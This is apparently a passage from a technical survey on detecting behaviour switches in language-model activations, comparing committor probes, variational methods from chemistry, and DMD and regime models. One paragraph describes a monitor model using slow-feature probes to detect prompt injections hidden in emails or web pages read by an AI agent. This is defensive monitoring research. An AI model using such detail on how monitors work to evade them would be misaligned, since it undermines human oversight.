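Combining several layers gave similar correlations, up to 0.96. The lead was positive in every version but much shorter with the stricter templates, so the figure of 17 to 31 tokens applies only to the original templates. Averages also overstate the typical lead, which had a median of 10 tokens on the original parity task.

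Transfer between versions was weaker, especially to the reworded template. But a single linear probe trained on all three parity versions had a correlation of at least 0.93 on each. One direction can therefore work for all three, though training on only one or two may not find it. The direction could also be a mixture of features, each useful for a different template, in which case it might fail on a fourth.

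Another concern is that the probe might partly track how far the model has got through the template. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a bottleneck with two groups of eight numbers, one to predict $\delta$ and the other to predict position. On the original template, the first group had a correlation of 0.94 with $\delta$, but the second group's correlation with $\delta$ was still 0.72, so the bottleneck only partly separated $\delta$ from position.

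The lead is also easier to measure afterwards than to use in real time. On the original task, $\delta$ changed sign about four times per response before the verdict. A simple rule that stopped once $|\delta|$ was at least 2 and $\delta$ had kept the same sign for three tokens predicted the eventual answer only 52% of the time. With the stricter templates, rules tuned on training responses were right on 90% to 100% of held-out responses, but they also required the model to have reached a certain point in the template.

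Even the strongest steering never flipped a written verdict, and it changed which answer $\delta$ favoured in only 1.6% of cases. Some individual attention heads predicted $\delta$ with a correlation of up to 0.97, but steering through the most predictive ones worked no better than steering through randomly chosen heads.

### The current answer and the eventual answer

Because $\delta$ measures the model's preference if it answered now, even a perfect probe for $\delta$ is not a committor probe. Suppose a model has to decide whether 91 is prime, and has so far written that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If it had to answer immediately, it would say "prime" with probability 0.95, so $\delta$ is about 3. But in 90% of rollouts it goes on to try 7, finds that $91 = 7 \times 13$, and answers "not prime", so the committor for "prime" is 0.10.

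If the model almost always checks 7 on this question, the committor is low from the start, because the eventual answer is never in much doubt. When the model tries 7, $\delta$ might still fall from 3 to −5, which would look like a dramatic switch.

Suppose the model had instead added "That is enough checking". An immediate answer would still be "prime" with probability 0.95, and the model would now nearly always answer immediately, so the committor would also be about 0.95. The two partial responses have the same $\delta$ but very different committors, so no formula that uses only $\delta$ can predict both.

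*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* gives an exact relation between the two quantities. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability of answering B if stopped at step $t$, and $q_t$ the committor. The two are equal when the response ends, and $q_t$ is a martingale, so

$$q_t - \pi_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{total future change in } \pi \mid \text{text so far}]$$

In the first version of the example, this is $0.10 - 0.95 = -0.85$.

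This relation also provides a check on a committor probe. Among ordinary sampled responses where the probe predicts 0.3, its average prediction 20 tokens later should still be 0.3, counting finished responses as 0 or 1. A steady rise or fall would mean the probe is tracking something else, perhaps the current answer. Passing is only weak evidence that the probe tracks the committor, since a probe that always predicted the overall average would also pass.

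Other studies of reasoning also measure the current answer. In a multiple-choice version, Boppana and colleagues cut off the reasoning, request an answer and read the probabilities of the four options. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the end of each sentence to detect where confidence in an immediate answer jumps, and found that it worked across several model families. These methods are suitable for finding when the current answer changes, but they can give the wrong time for when the eventual answer became likely.

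Researchers who want to predict the committor can use $\delta$ as another baseline. They could fit one model to the rollout counts using $\delta$ alone and another using both $\delta$ and the activation, then compare them on new prompts. The rollouts would need random sampling, unlike the greedy responses that Zhang and colleagues studied. If adding the activation did not improve the predictions, the probe would have provided no information about the eventual answer beyond what is already available from the current answer.

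## Variational methods and what they assume

Variational methods find an unknown function by giving every candidate a score that only the right function optimises. For example, a soap film on a wire frame settles into the shape with the smallest area, so you can find its height at every point by minimising the area.

Chemists use variational methods to find two different functions. The committor minimises a kind of energy for a chosen pair of states, A and B. The slowest mode needs no A or B, and maximises the correlation between its value now and its value one lag time later. In a molecule with two long-lived shapes, the slowest mode is almost constant within each shape and changes between them roughly where the committor does. The two functions are therefore easy to confuse, but they can be completely different in generated text.

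### The energy principle for committors

The principle applies to a system that moves according to

$$dX = -\nabla U(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2/\beta}\;dW$$

Here $X$ is the system's position and $U$ is its energy at each point. The term $-\nabla U$ pushes the system toward lower energy, and $dW$ is a random push, equally strong in every direction. A larger $\beta$ (a lower temperature) makes the random pushes weaker. In the long run, the system visits each point $x$ in proportion to $e^{-\beta U(x)}$, so it spends most of its time at low energies.

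Khoo, Lu and Ying (2018), in *Solving for high dimensional committor functions using artificial neural networks*, find the committor by minimising

$$I(q) = \frac{1}{Z}\int |\nabla q(x)|^2\, e^{-\beta U(x)}\,dx, \qquad q = 0 \text{ on } A,\quad q = 1 \text{ on } B$$

The integral covers everything outside A and B, $|\nabla q|$ is the steepness of $q$, and $Z$ makes the weights sum to 1. The score is therefore the average squared steepness of $q$ over the states the system visits. Since $q$ has to rise from 0 to 1 somewhere, the score is lowest when it rises in states the system rarely visits.

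Suppose the path from A to B has three segments of equal length, and the system spends 10 times as long in each outer segment as in the middle one. Up to a constant factor, a $q$ that rises steadily by one third per segment scores $(10 + 1 + 10)/9 = 2.33$. The lowest-scoring $q$ rises in each segment in inverse proportion to the time spent there, from 0 to 0.08, then 0.92, then 1. It scores 0.83, and five sixths of its rise is in the rarely visited middle segment.

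To see why the minimiser is the committor, add a small change $\lambda\eta$ to the best $q$, where $\eta$ is any smooth function that is zero on A and B. The score can't improve, so its derivative at $\lambda = 0$ must be zero:

$$\int \nabla q \cdot \nabla \eta\; e^{-\beta U}\,dx = 0$$

Integrating by parts moves the derivative off $\eta$ (assuming nothing is left over at the outer edge of the space):

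$$\int \eta\;\nabla\cdot\bigl(e^{-\beta U}\nabla q\bigr)\,dx = 0$$

This holds for every $\eta$ only if the expression multiplying $\eta$ is zero everywhere. Expanding that expression and dividing by $\beta e^{-\beta U}$ gives

$$\beta^{-1}\Delta q - \nabla U\cdot\nabla q = 0$$

where $\Delta q$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $q$. The left side is the average rate at which $q$ changes as the system moves. Setting it to zero gives the backward equation in continuous form, and with the values on A and B fixed, its solution is the committor.

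The integral does not depend on the order in which the system visits its states, so shuffling a recording would leave the score unchanged. This is not a problem here because $U$ and $\beta$ determine both how common each state is and how the system moves.

#### Training a neural network on it

Khoo and colleagues represent $q$ with a neural network and train it to lower the average squared steepness over simulated states. They add a penalty when the network departs from 0 on the boundary of A or from 1 on the boundary of B. Computing the score requires only first derivatives of the network, whereas checking the differential equation directly would require second derivatives, which take more computation. The score's minimum is also proportional to the rate of switching.

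Li and colleagues avoid the penalties by building the boundary values into the formula:

$$q = (1-\chi_A)\bigl[(1-\chi_B)\,\tilde q + \chi_B\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the network's output, and $\chi_A$ and $\chi_B$ are smooth functions that equal 1 on the boundaries of A and B and fall to 0 a short distance away. The formula gives exactly 0 on A and 1 on B for any network output.

Li and colleagues were mainly concerned about having too few crossings between A and B in the data. If every sampled state lies near A or B, the network's output can rise entirely within the empty region between them without adding to the loss, and the data do not determine where in that region this happens. They therefore simulated one test system at twice its real temperature. The barrier was about ten times the thermal energy at the real temperature, so doubling the temperature made states at the top about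 $e^5 \approx 150$ times more common relative to those at the bottom. They corrected for the higher temperature by giving each state a weight that depends on its energy.

Kang, Trizio and Parrinello (2024), in *Computing the Committor with the Committor*, sample the transition region from the start, using the current estimate of $q$ to add an artificial energy:

$$V(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln |\nabla q(x)|^2$$

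$V$ is low where $q$ is steep, so it draws the simulation towards the transition. The method alternates between sampling and refitting $q$ until $q$ stops changing, as in the loop with multilevel splitting, but it weights the samples to correct for $V$.

The first estimate is a classifier trained to separate states simulated in A from states simulated in B, much like a probe trained on finished examples of each behaviour. On a standard two-dimensional test surface, the first estimate's halfway line was straight, but after a few iterations it matched the correct curve.

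The minimum score also helps to choose inputs, because adding a relevant input lowers it and adding an irrelevant one barely changes it. For alanine dipeptide in a vacuum, Kang and colleagues started with the angle $\phi$ and tried adding each of the other angles. Adding $\theta$ lowered the minimum most, which agrees with an earlier result by Bolhuis and colleagues. A network given 45 distances between atoms reached a minimum of 1.1 in arbitrary units. After examining which distances mattered, Kang and colleagues tried a single number, the height of one oxygen atom above a plane through three other atoms, and reached 1.2, which is the same within statistical error.

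### Residuals instead of energies

A residual method penalises violations of the backward equation directly. Suppose $x'$ is the state $k$ steps after $x$, or the finished state if the run ends sooner. The committor satisfies $q(x) = \mathbb{E}[q(x') \mid x]$, so one can minimise the average of

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[q(x') \mid x] - q(x)\bigr)^2$$

The square makes this awkward to estimate. With one continuation per state, the natural estimate is $(q(x') - q(x))^2$, which also penalises the random jumps that a correct committor must make. Pigeon and colleagues describe a solution that uses two independent continuations, $x'_1$ and $x'_2$, from each state and averages

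$$\bigl(q(x'_1) - q(x)\bigr)\bigl(q(x'_2) - q(x)\bigr)$$

The random parts are independent, so they cancel on average. This works for any Markov system, reversible or not, and for any set of starting states that covers the relevant region.

Pigeon and colleagues' own method needs only one continuation because it subtracts the noise. It relies on Itô's formula, the rule for how a function changes along a randomly moving path. For the committor, the formula reduces to

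$$q(X_{\text{end}}) - q(X_{\text{start}}) = \sqrt{2/\beta}\int \nabla q(X_t)\cdot dW_t$$

Every change in the committor comes from the random pushes. If the simulation records those pushes, the change in the committor should match the change calculated from them on each trajectory, not just on average. The training score is the squared difference between the two. A variant applies the same idea to $\log q$ and $\log(1-q)$, which gives more weight to errors where $q$ is near 0 or 1.

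On the same two-dimensional surface, the new score was slightly more accurate than three energy-based scores trained on the same number of states, and the logarithmic variant was more accurate still. The new score outperformed the method with two continuations by a wider margin when both used the same amount of simulation. Pigeon and colleagues think this is because the new score uses every point on a trajectory, while the two-continuation method uses only the two ends. They present these tests as a demonstration on simple systems, so the results don't show which score would be most accurate in thousands of dimensions.

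### Slow modes

To find a slow mode, researchers look for a function $f$ of the state whose value now best predicts its own value one lag time, $\tau$, later. For a reversible system in its long-run distribution,

$$\lambda = \max_f\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t)\,f(x_{t+\tau})\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}[f] = 0,\quad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = 1$$

The conditions rule out constants, which persist trivially. With unlimited data, no guess for $f$ can score above the true maximum, so a higher score always means a better approximation. If the correlation decays exponentially, its timescale is

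$$t = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda}$$

Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, show that if $f$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, the best weights $w$ solve

$$C(\tau)\,w = \lambda\, C(0)\,w$$

Here $C(0)$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs at one moment, and $C(\tau)$ contains the covariances between inputs now and inputs one lag time later. Statisticians already knew this method as time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA).

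Take two independent coordinates. The first, $x$, has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next. The second, $y$, has variance 25 and a correlation of 0.1.

| Coordinate | Share of variance | Correlation after one step | Timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 4% | 0.99 | 99.5 |
| $y$ | 96% | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| $x + y$ | 100% | 0.13 | 0.5 |

The first principal component is $y$, because $y$ varies most. TICA picks $x$, but only because it divides by the variance, as the raw covariance after one step is 2.5 for $y$ and 0.99 for $x$. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues found this problem in a real molecule, a flexible 30-residue protein fragment whose largest motions were not its slowest.

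The same problem can arise when researchers use principal components to reduce the dimension of activations before looking for slow modes. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), 40 components accounted for about half the variance of activations recorded sentence by sentence. A slow coordinate with little variance could easily be in the half left out.

#### VAMP, for systems that are not reversible

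The reversible formula uses the same function at both moments, which can hide a regular pattern. Suppose a model cycles through four stages of reasoning in a fixed order: plan, compute, check, revise. If we place the stages at the quarter points of a circle, with coordinates $a$ and $b$, each step is a quarter turn, so neither coordinate is correlated with its own value one step later. The formula would rate both as fast, although the current value of $b$ perfectly predicts the next value of $a$.

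Wu and Noé (2017), in *Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data*, allow a different function at each moment:

$$\sigma = \max_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t)\,g(x_{t+\tau})\bigr]$$

Each function has mean 0 and variance 1 over its own moment, so the distribution can change between the two. In the cycle, $f = b$ and $g = -a$ give $\sigma = 1$. This is the variational approach for Markov processes, or VAMP. If $f$ and $g$ are weighted sums of the inputs, the best scores are the singular values of

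$$C_{00}^{-1/2}\, C_{01}\, C_{11}^{-1/2}$$

where $C_{00}$ and $C_{11}$ are the covariances at the earlier and later moments and $C_{01}$ is the covariance between them. The calculation is the same as canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method for relating two sets of measurements. For a stationary, reversible system, the best $f$ and $g$ are the same function (apart from a possible change of sign), and the slow-mode formula returns.

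The drawback of this greater generality is that a singular value does not convert into a timescale, as *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) points out. It measures how well the present predicts the future at one lag, which does not determine how well it does so at other lags.

VAMP also overfits easily. If activations have 2,560 entries, $f$ and $g$ each have 2,560 weights. With fewer than about 5,120 pairs of moments, some choice of weights will produce a perfect correlation even in pure noise. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so more pairs are needed in practice, and researchers should compare scores on new prompts.

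If neural networks replace the weighted sums, training can become unstable. Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Parametric SVD of Koopman Operator for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, trace this to the inverse matrices, which behave badly when the learned functions are nearly redundant, and which give biased gradients when estimated from small batches. They propose a score with the same optimum that avoids the inverses:

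$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf f(x_t)^\top \mathbf g(x_{t+\tau})\bigr] + \operatorname{tr}\bigl(M_f M_g\bigr)$$

Training minimises this score, where $\mathbf f$ and $\mathbf g$ are the lists of learned functions and $M_f$ and $M_g$ are their average products at the earlier and later moments.

### How well the assumptions fit text generation

The methods differ in what they require:

| Assumption | Energy principle | Itô residual | Two-continuation residual | TICA | VAMP |
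|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stationarity | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Markov state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known noise | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separated timescales | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enough crossings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

TICA and VAMP can run without separated timescales. They need them only if the slow mode is supposed to match the behaviour switch.

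#### Reversibility

A system is reversible if, in the long run, it goes from $x$ to $x'$ as often as from $x'$ to $x$. Text generation is completely irreversible, because a response only gains tokens.

The energy principle can then select the wrong function. For a process that moves in steps, the principle amounts to minimising the average squared change, $(q(x_{t+1}) - q(x_t))^2$, with $q$ fixed at 0 in A and 1 in B. Suppose a model's next token will settle its answer, with equal chances of A and B, and the response will then continue for nine more tokens. The true committor jumps from 0.5 to 0 or 1 at the first token and stays there, so its squared changes total 0.25. A function that moves in ten equal steps, such as 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 1, has a total of only 0.025. The principle would therefore select the gradual ramp and miss the abrupt switch. The residual with two continuations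 avoids this error because it is zero for the true committor but not for the ramp.

One could also apply the original integral to activations by averaging the squared steepness of $q$ over a large recorded set. Since the integral ignores the order of states, the result would be the committor of an imaginary reversible system that visits the same activations, with equal noise in every direction. This committor need not be related to what the language model writes next. No published study appears to have used the energy principle on language-model activations. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) does use the order of states, learning coarse states of reasoning with a predictive objective.

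The definition of the committor does not depend on reversibility. *Reactive path ensembles within nonequilibrium steady-states* (Singh and Limmer, 2025) uses the backward equation for physical systems driven by outside forces, where it still holds. In such systems the usual route from A to B can differ from the route back. A model may similarly lose its persona in one way and recover it in another, so one coordinate may not describe both.

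#### Stationarity

A stationary process has the same distribution of states at every moment, but a response starts with a prompt and ends with an answer, so its distribution changes along the way. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) also cites evidence that correlations between activations vary along a sequence. TICA incorrectly identifies the resulting drift as slow dynamics.

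VAMP can be used on data that drift, but its result is then an average over the moments the researchers included. At a lag of 10 tokens, a 2,000-token response supplies 1,990 pairs and a 200-token one supplies 190. Without reweighting, long responses dominate the fit, and they may be the ones where the model had difficulty.

#### A Markov state

The full text so far is Markov, but VAMP can't rank functions of it. A longer text contains the shorter one, so for any function $f$ of the current text, there is a function $g$ of the later text that removes the last few tokens and computes $f$ exactly. Every function therefore gets a perfect score of 1. Deterministic systems cause a related failure, which is why Jeong and colleagues exclude them. Using activations instead of the text restricts the choice of functions, but a sufficiently flexible network could still raise its score by recovering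 more of the earlier text.

A summary of one activation avoids this problem but is generally not Markov, which can bias the residual methods. Suppose one opening leads to B 90% of the time and another leads to B 10% of the time. A full stop follows each opening, and the summary has the same value at both full stops. If the two openings are equally common, a residual method with a lag of one token assigns the full stop a 0.5 probability of leading to B, and therefore assigns 0.5 to each opening. A lag of two tokens skips the full stop and can recover 0.9 and 0.1. Longer lags often help, and Wu and Noé note that physical systems observed through only some of their variables can look Markov at long enough lags.

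A probe fitted to complete rollouts gives 0.9 and 0.1 at the openings, whatever happens in between. Residual methods need less computation because they use short continuations, but they rely on the Markov property at every step.

#### Known noise

Text generation has an advantage here because the model computes the exact probability of every possible next token. But the randomness comes from choosing between discrete tokens, while Itô's formula in the form above requires small Gaussian perturbations of known strength. Applying it unchanged to activations would mean wrongly attributing jumps between tokens to Gaussian noise.

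The known probabilities offer a replacement. Researchers can compute

$$\sum_w p(w \mid x)\, q(xw) - q(x)$$

where $xw$ is the text with token $w$ added. This is the one-step residual with no sampling error. Each token requires another run of the model, so in practice they would keep the likely tokens and sample from the rest.

#### Separated timescales

A slow mode shows a switch clearly when one process is much slower than all the others. Language may not have such a gap between timescales. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) explain in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that correlations in a simple Markov process decay exponentially, while those in text with nested structure, such as sentences within paragraphs within chapters, tend to decay more slowly, following a power law with no single timescale. Luo and colleagues found that the persistence of features in two language models varied continuously,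 with many fast features and a small tail of slow ones.

When several modes have nearly equal correlations, a small change in the data or the lag can mix them. The leading mode might mostly track topic in one sample and a blend of topic and style in another. The committor does not require a gap between correlations, because A and B define it directly.

#### Enough crossings

A dataset can contain many tokens but few switches. If 1% of 1,000 responses switch once, the data contain only ten switches, even if they contain half a million tokens. With so few switches, the energy score barely constrains where the committor rises, and a residual method has few states with intermediate committors to learn from.

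Slow-mode methods give misleading results when no response switches between A and B. The behaviour is then perfectly correlated over time, but so is every other property that differs between responses and never changes within one. Deliberately collecting responses that switch fixes this, though the data must be weighted if the method needs natural proportions.

### Why the slowest mode may be topic or position

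Slow-mode methods reward persistence, and a behaviour switch is rarely the most persistent thing in a response. Suppose every response has 200 tokens. Half of the responses switch behaviour after token 50 and the other half after token 150. With a lag of 10 tokens, and with means and variances pooled over both moments, the reversible formula gives:

| Coordinate | Correlation | Apparent timescale |
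|---|---|---|
| Topic, constant within each response | 1 | Infinite |
| Token position | 0.984 | 602 tokens |
| Behaviour, −1 before the switch and 1 after | 0.895 | 90 tokens |

The switch comes last, although it is the only one of the three that involves a change of behaviour. The timescale for position is also meaningless, since position only counts upwards. At a lag of one token, that timescale becomes 6,600. A genuine slow mode of a Markov system should have about the same timescale at every lag, so researchers should always calculate it at several.

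Keeping more modes does not necessarily solve the problem. If two slow coordinates are independent, their product is also a slow mode, and its correlation is the product of theirs. Topic-like and style-like coordinates with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 produce a third mode at 0.97, which ranks above the switch at 0.895. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *Score the Algebra, Not the Span*, call the resulting loss of faster components "linear masking". They built a ten-dimensional system with two slow components and six fast ones. VAMP with neural networks recovered nothing about the fast components with 80 modes and began to recover them only at about 100. A score that counts everything computable from the coordinates, including their products, recovered all eight components with ten coordinates.

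Real activations contain large persistent parts. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) describes raw activations as often dominated by content specific to the token or prompt. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how the similarity between two activations changes with their distance apart in a text, using five models with 160 million to nine billion parameters. The similarity levelled off above zero at long distances, and this plateau was higher in deeper layers. The plateau came from each text's average activation, since it remained when they shuffled the tokens.

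Luo and colleagues tested what the slowest features represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder in which each feature $j$ keeps a running value:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activity at token $t$, and $\lambda_j$ is its persistence, which is learned in training. Exam questions from different subjects were then joined into one text, and a probe was trained to identify the current subject. Choosing the slowest features worked nearly as well as choosing them using subject labels. An unsupervised search for slow modes in ordinary text is therefore likely to find the subject first.

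There are several ways to remove the unwanted modes, each with a drawback:

- Subtracting the average activation at each position removes much of the effect of position, but also part of the switch if most responses switch at about the same token.
- Subtracting each response's own average removes its topic. That average includes tokens after the switch, so the coordinate is not available in real time, and a probe trained on it could learn the outcome from the future.
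- Using many responses to a single prompt keeps the topic nearly constant without looking ahead, but the result may not apply to other prompts.

*Priors in Time* (2025) instead splits each activation into a slow part, predictable from the earlier context, and a fast part that is new at the current token. Discarding the slow part would remove much of the topic, but it could also remove a persona that has lasted for many turns.

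Slow features can still be useful for tracking behaviour. Luo and colleagues took transcripts in which an AI agent had read either harmless content or a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. They replayed these through Gemma-2-2B, a separate model acting as a monitor, and recorded its activations. A probe on fast features detected the injection well at the end of the suspect passage, but its accuracy fell towards chance further on. A probe on the slowest 1% of features retained a clearer signal in tests up to 350 tokens past the passage. Selecting slow features narrowed the search, but the probe still needed labels to identify the relevant coordinate among them.

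## Fitting slow modes and regimes to language-model activations

Researchers have fitted two families of dynamical models to the activations of real language models. The first uses one linear map, whose eigenvectors give the slow modes. The second assumes that the network moves between a few hidden regimes, each with its own linear map. Neither needs labels for behaviours A and B, so a mode or regime can fit the activations well but be unrelated to a behaviour switch.

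### One linear map and its modes

Let the columns of $X$ be activations at successive moments, and let the columns of $Y$ be the activations one step later. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) finds the matrix that best turns each column of $X$ into the matching column of $Y$:

$$A = \arg\min_{A'} \lVert Y - A'X \rVert_F^2 = Y X^{+}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, and $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists even when $X$ is not square. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ belongs to a pattern that the map multiplies by $\lambda$ at every step. The pattern fades if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, persists if it is close to 1 and grows if it is above 1. If $\lambda$ is complex, the pattern also rotates.

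Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ has a mode $v$, a direction in activation space that satisfies $Av = \lambda v$. It also has a left eigenvector $w$, which satisfies $w^\top A = \lambda w^\top$ and gives a summary coordinate, $w^\top h$. With centred data, $w$ solves the same equation as the weights in TICA, though DMD does not assume reversibility.

The two vectors can be quite different. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

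acting on a state with entries $a$ and $b$. The slow mode, with eigenvalue 0.9, is the direction $(1, 0)$, but the slow coordinate is $7a + 5b$. From the state $(1, 1)$, the map leads to $(1.4, 0.2)$. The slow coordinate falls from 12 to 10.8, exactly 10%, while the projection onto the slow mode rises from 1 to 1.4. Anyone who wants a coordinate should therefore use the left eigenvector.

A transformer is not linear, and the usual justification for DMD is the Koopman operator, $\mathcal{K}$. It acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself:

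$$(\mathcal{K}g)(h) = g(F(h))$$

where $F$ is the rule that takes one state to the next. $\mathcal{K}$ is linear in $g$ even if $F$ is not linear in $h$. For example, if $F$ squares a positive number, the function $\ln h$ simply doubles at each step. DMD approximates $\mathcal{K}$ using only the entries of the activation, and extended versions add nonlinear functions of them. *ReLaX* (2025) warns that DMD often produces spurious eigenvalues in complex systems with a continuous range of them. Language may well be such a system, since the persistence of its features seems to vary continuously.

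### Modes across the layers of a transformer

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied DMD by treating layer depth as time. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, they ran 100 questions through Qwen2.5-3B and fitted one linear map to all the transitions between layers. In five subjects, they compared the map with a baseline that predicts no change between layers. The map's average error was 19% of the length of the next activation, compared with 24.5% for the baseline. Much of the map's apparent accuracy therefore comes from each layer changing the activation only a little.

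The fit had an $R^2$ of about 0.99 in the middle of the network, 0.73 at the last layer and roughly zero at the first. This $R^2$ is a lenient measure because it equals one minus the squared relative error, so a prediction of no change with a 24.5% error would score 0.94. A nonlinear version of DMD did much worse than the linear one, with an error of at least 64%.

Kayal and Dashti then used the space spanned by a subject's 50 strongest modes as its fingerprint. For 72% of subjects, the most similar fingerprint belonged to a subject in the same broad category, compared with 24% by chance. Fingerprints from two separate halves of a subject's questions matched 97% of the time. The modes therefore identify the topic reliably, which is a risk with an unsupervised method, but one or two numbers are not enough to capture it. A single mode found subjects with related names 19% of the time, barely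 better than the 16% expected by chance. Ten modes reached 61%, and the score levelled off at about 75% with 30 to 50 modes.

The dynamics may not have contributed much to these fingerprints. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with a static baseline, such as the average activation for each subject, which might identify topics equally well. They also did not intervene on the modes.

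#### A test on a known circuit

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, did intervene. Their main question was whether the eigenvalues are a property of the network or of the fitting procedure. They fitted a separate map at each layer,

$$\Psi(h_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(h_\ell) + B\,u_\ell$$

where $\Psi$ is a list of functions of the activation (principal components plus random sine and cosine features) and $u_\ell$ is the output of attention. They prove that the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of samples, provided that the functions in $\Psi$ at the next layer are always combinations of those at the current one. Qwen3-8B-Base came close to this rate. GPT-2 small was slower, and at its measured rate halving the error would take about 11 times as much data instead of four.

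They then looked at indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability in GPT-2 small to particular groups of attention heads, so it offers a known answer to compare with. The results were mostly negative:

- The modes did not line up with the known heads. Even with 96 of the 128 modes, the alignment with the heads that copy the correct name was only 0.260. A random subspace scored 0.125, and the target was 0.8.
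- Removing the eight most relevant modes reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 25%. Removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%, and random directions never reduced it by more than 7%.
- The selection was not stable. When Dhor and Chen chose the 16 most relevant modes again from new data, the agreement between the two sets was only 0.290.

The last result matters most for a summary coordinate, because eigenvalues can be reproducible even when the directions a researcher would pick are not. The modes did worse than principal components partly because principal components are the best linear summary of the layer they come from, and modes that are not at right angles, as in the two-by-two example, cannot all coincide with them. Principal components also predicted later layers better at every distance tested, though their advantage shrank from 0.48 one layer ahead to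 0.12 nine layers ahead, on a scale where a random subspace scores 1 and the best possible subspace scores 0.

### What is lost when depth stands in for time

Each layer has its own weights, and when Dhor and Chen fitted the layers separately instead of pooling them, their prediction error fell by 39% in GPT-2 small, 22% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Qwen3-8B-Base. The eigenvalues of a pooled map like Kayal and Dashti's therefore describe an average over layers, which may not resemble any single layer.

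Attention is another difficulty because Dhor and Chen treat its output as an outside input, although the model computes it partly from the same activation. When they removed the part of this input that the activation could predict, the eigenvalues moved by five to nine times the sampling error. They consider this the sharpest open question in their framework.

Activations also grow longer with depth, by a factor of 4.3 over the layers studied in GPT-2 small. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the length to $\Psi$, the fit produced a growing mode with an eigenvalue of 1.137, close to the measured growth of 1.111 per layer. This agreement supports the method, but the growth is a general feature of the network, much as token position is of generated text.

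The main problem for studying behaviour switches is that none occur during a pass through the layers. The text stays fixed, so the committor has the same value at every layer. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 has a timescale of about 9.5 layers, but we can't infer from this how many sentences a behaviour will last.

### Regimes with their own dynamics

A switching linear dynamical system can follow a response as the model writes it. Let $z_t$ be the activation at step $t$, reduced to fewer dimensions, and let $s_t$ be a hidden regime numbered from 1 to $K$. The model is

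$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i) = T_{ij}$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is normal, with a spread that depends on the regime. If $T_{ii}$ is 0.9, the system stays in regime $i$ for ten steps on average.

Researchers observe $z_t$ but not $s_t$, so they estimate both the regimes and their dynamics with the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

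1. Start from a rough guess, for instance by clustering the activations.
2. For every step, calculate the probability of each regime given the whole sequence.
3. Refit each $A_k$ and $b_k$ by least squares, weighting each step by the probability that it belongs to regime $k$. Update $T$ from the expected number of transitions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops improving.

The likelihood never falls, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so trying several starting points helps. To choose $K$, researchers usually minimise the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is $-2\ln L + p \ln N$ for a model with likelihood $L$, $p$ parameters and $N$ observations. The penalty term, $p \ln N$, is substantial because each regime has about 2,500 parameters in 40 dimensions.

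Step 2 uses the future as well as the past, which can make the model look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose the next value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever came before. A model with two regimes, one with $b = 1$ and the other with $b = -1$, fits perfectly if it assigns each regime after seeing the result, but it can't forecast the next value better than chance.

### What regimes add in studies of reasoning

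*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* fitted this kind of model to eight language models. The other main study, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026), compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning. Both studies recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence.

| | *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* | Harrasse and colleagues |
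|---|---|---|
| Layer | Final | Middle and late |
| Reduction | 40 principal components | Learned encoder |
| Regimes | 4 | About 2 to 7 in use |
| Gain in $R^2$ over one linear map | 0.17 | 0.035 to 0.116 |

In the first study, $R^2$ on held-out responses rose from 0.51 with one linear map to 0.68 with four regimes. An ablation table in the same paper gives 0.58 for a single regime in the same 40 dimensions and 0.74 for the full model, without explaining why the latter differs from 0.68. The study used about 40,000 transitions from 9,800 responses, roughly four per response, which is too few to show much about how long a regime lasts. The researchers also discarded transitions in which the activation moved only slightly, which is when a model is most likely to be staying in the same regime. The fitted dynamics transferred fairly well to other tasks but poorly to other model families. A fit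 to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems scored 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on a different task and 0.48 on Mistral-7B.

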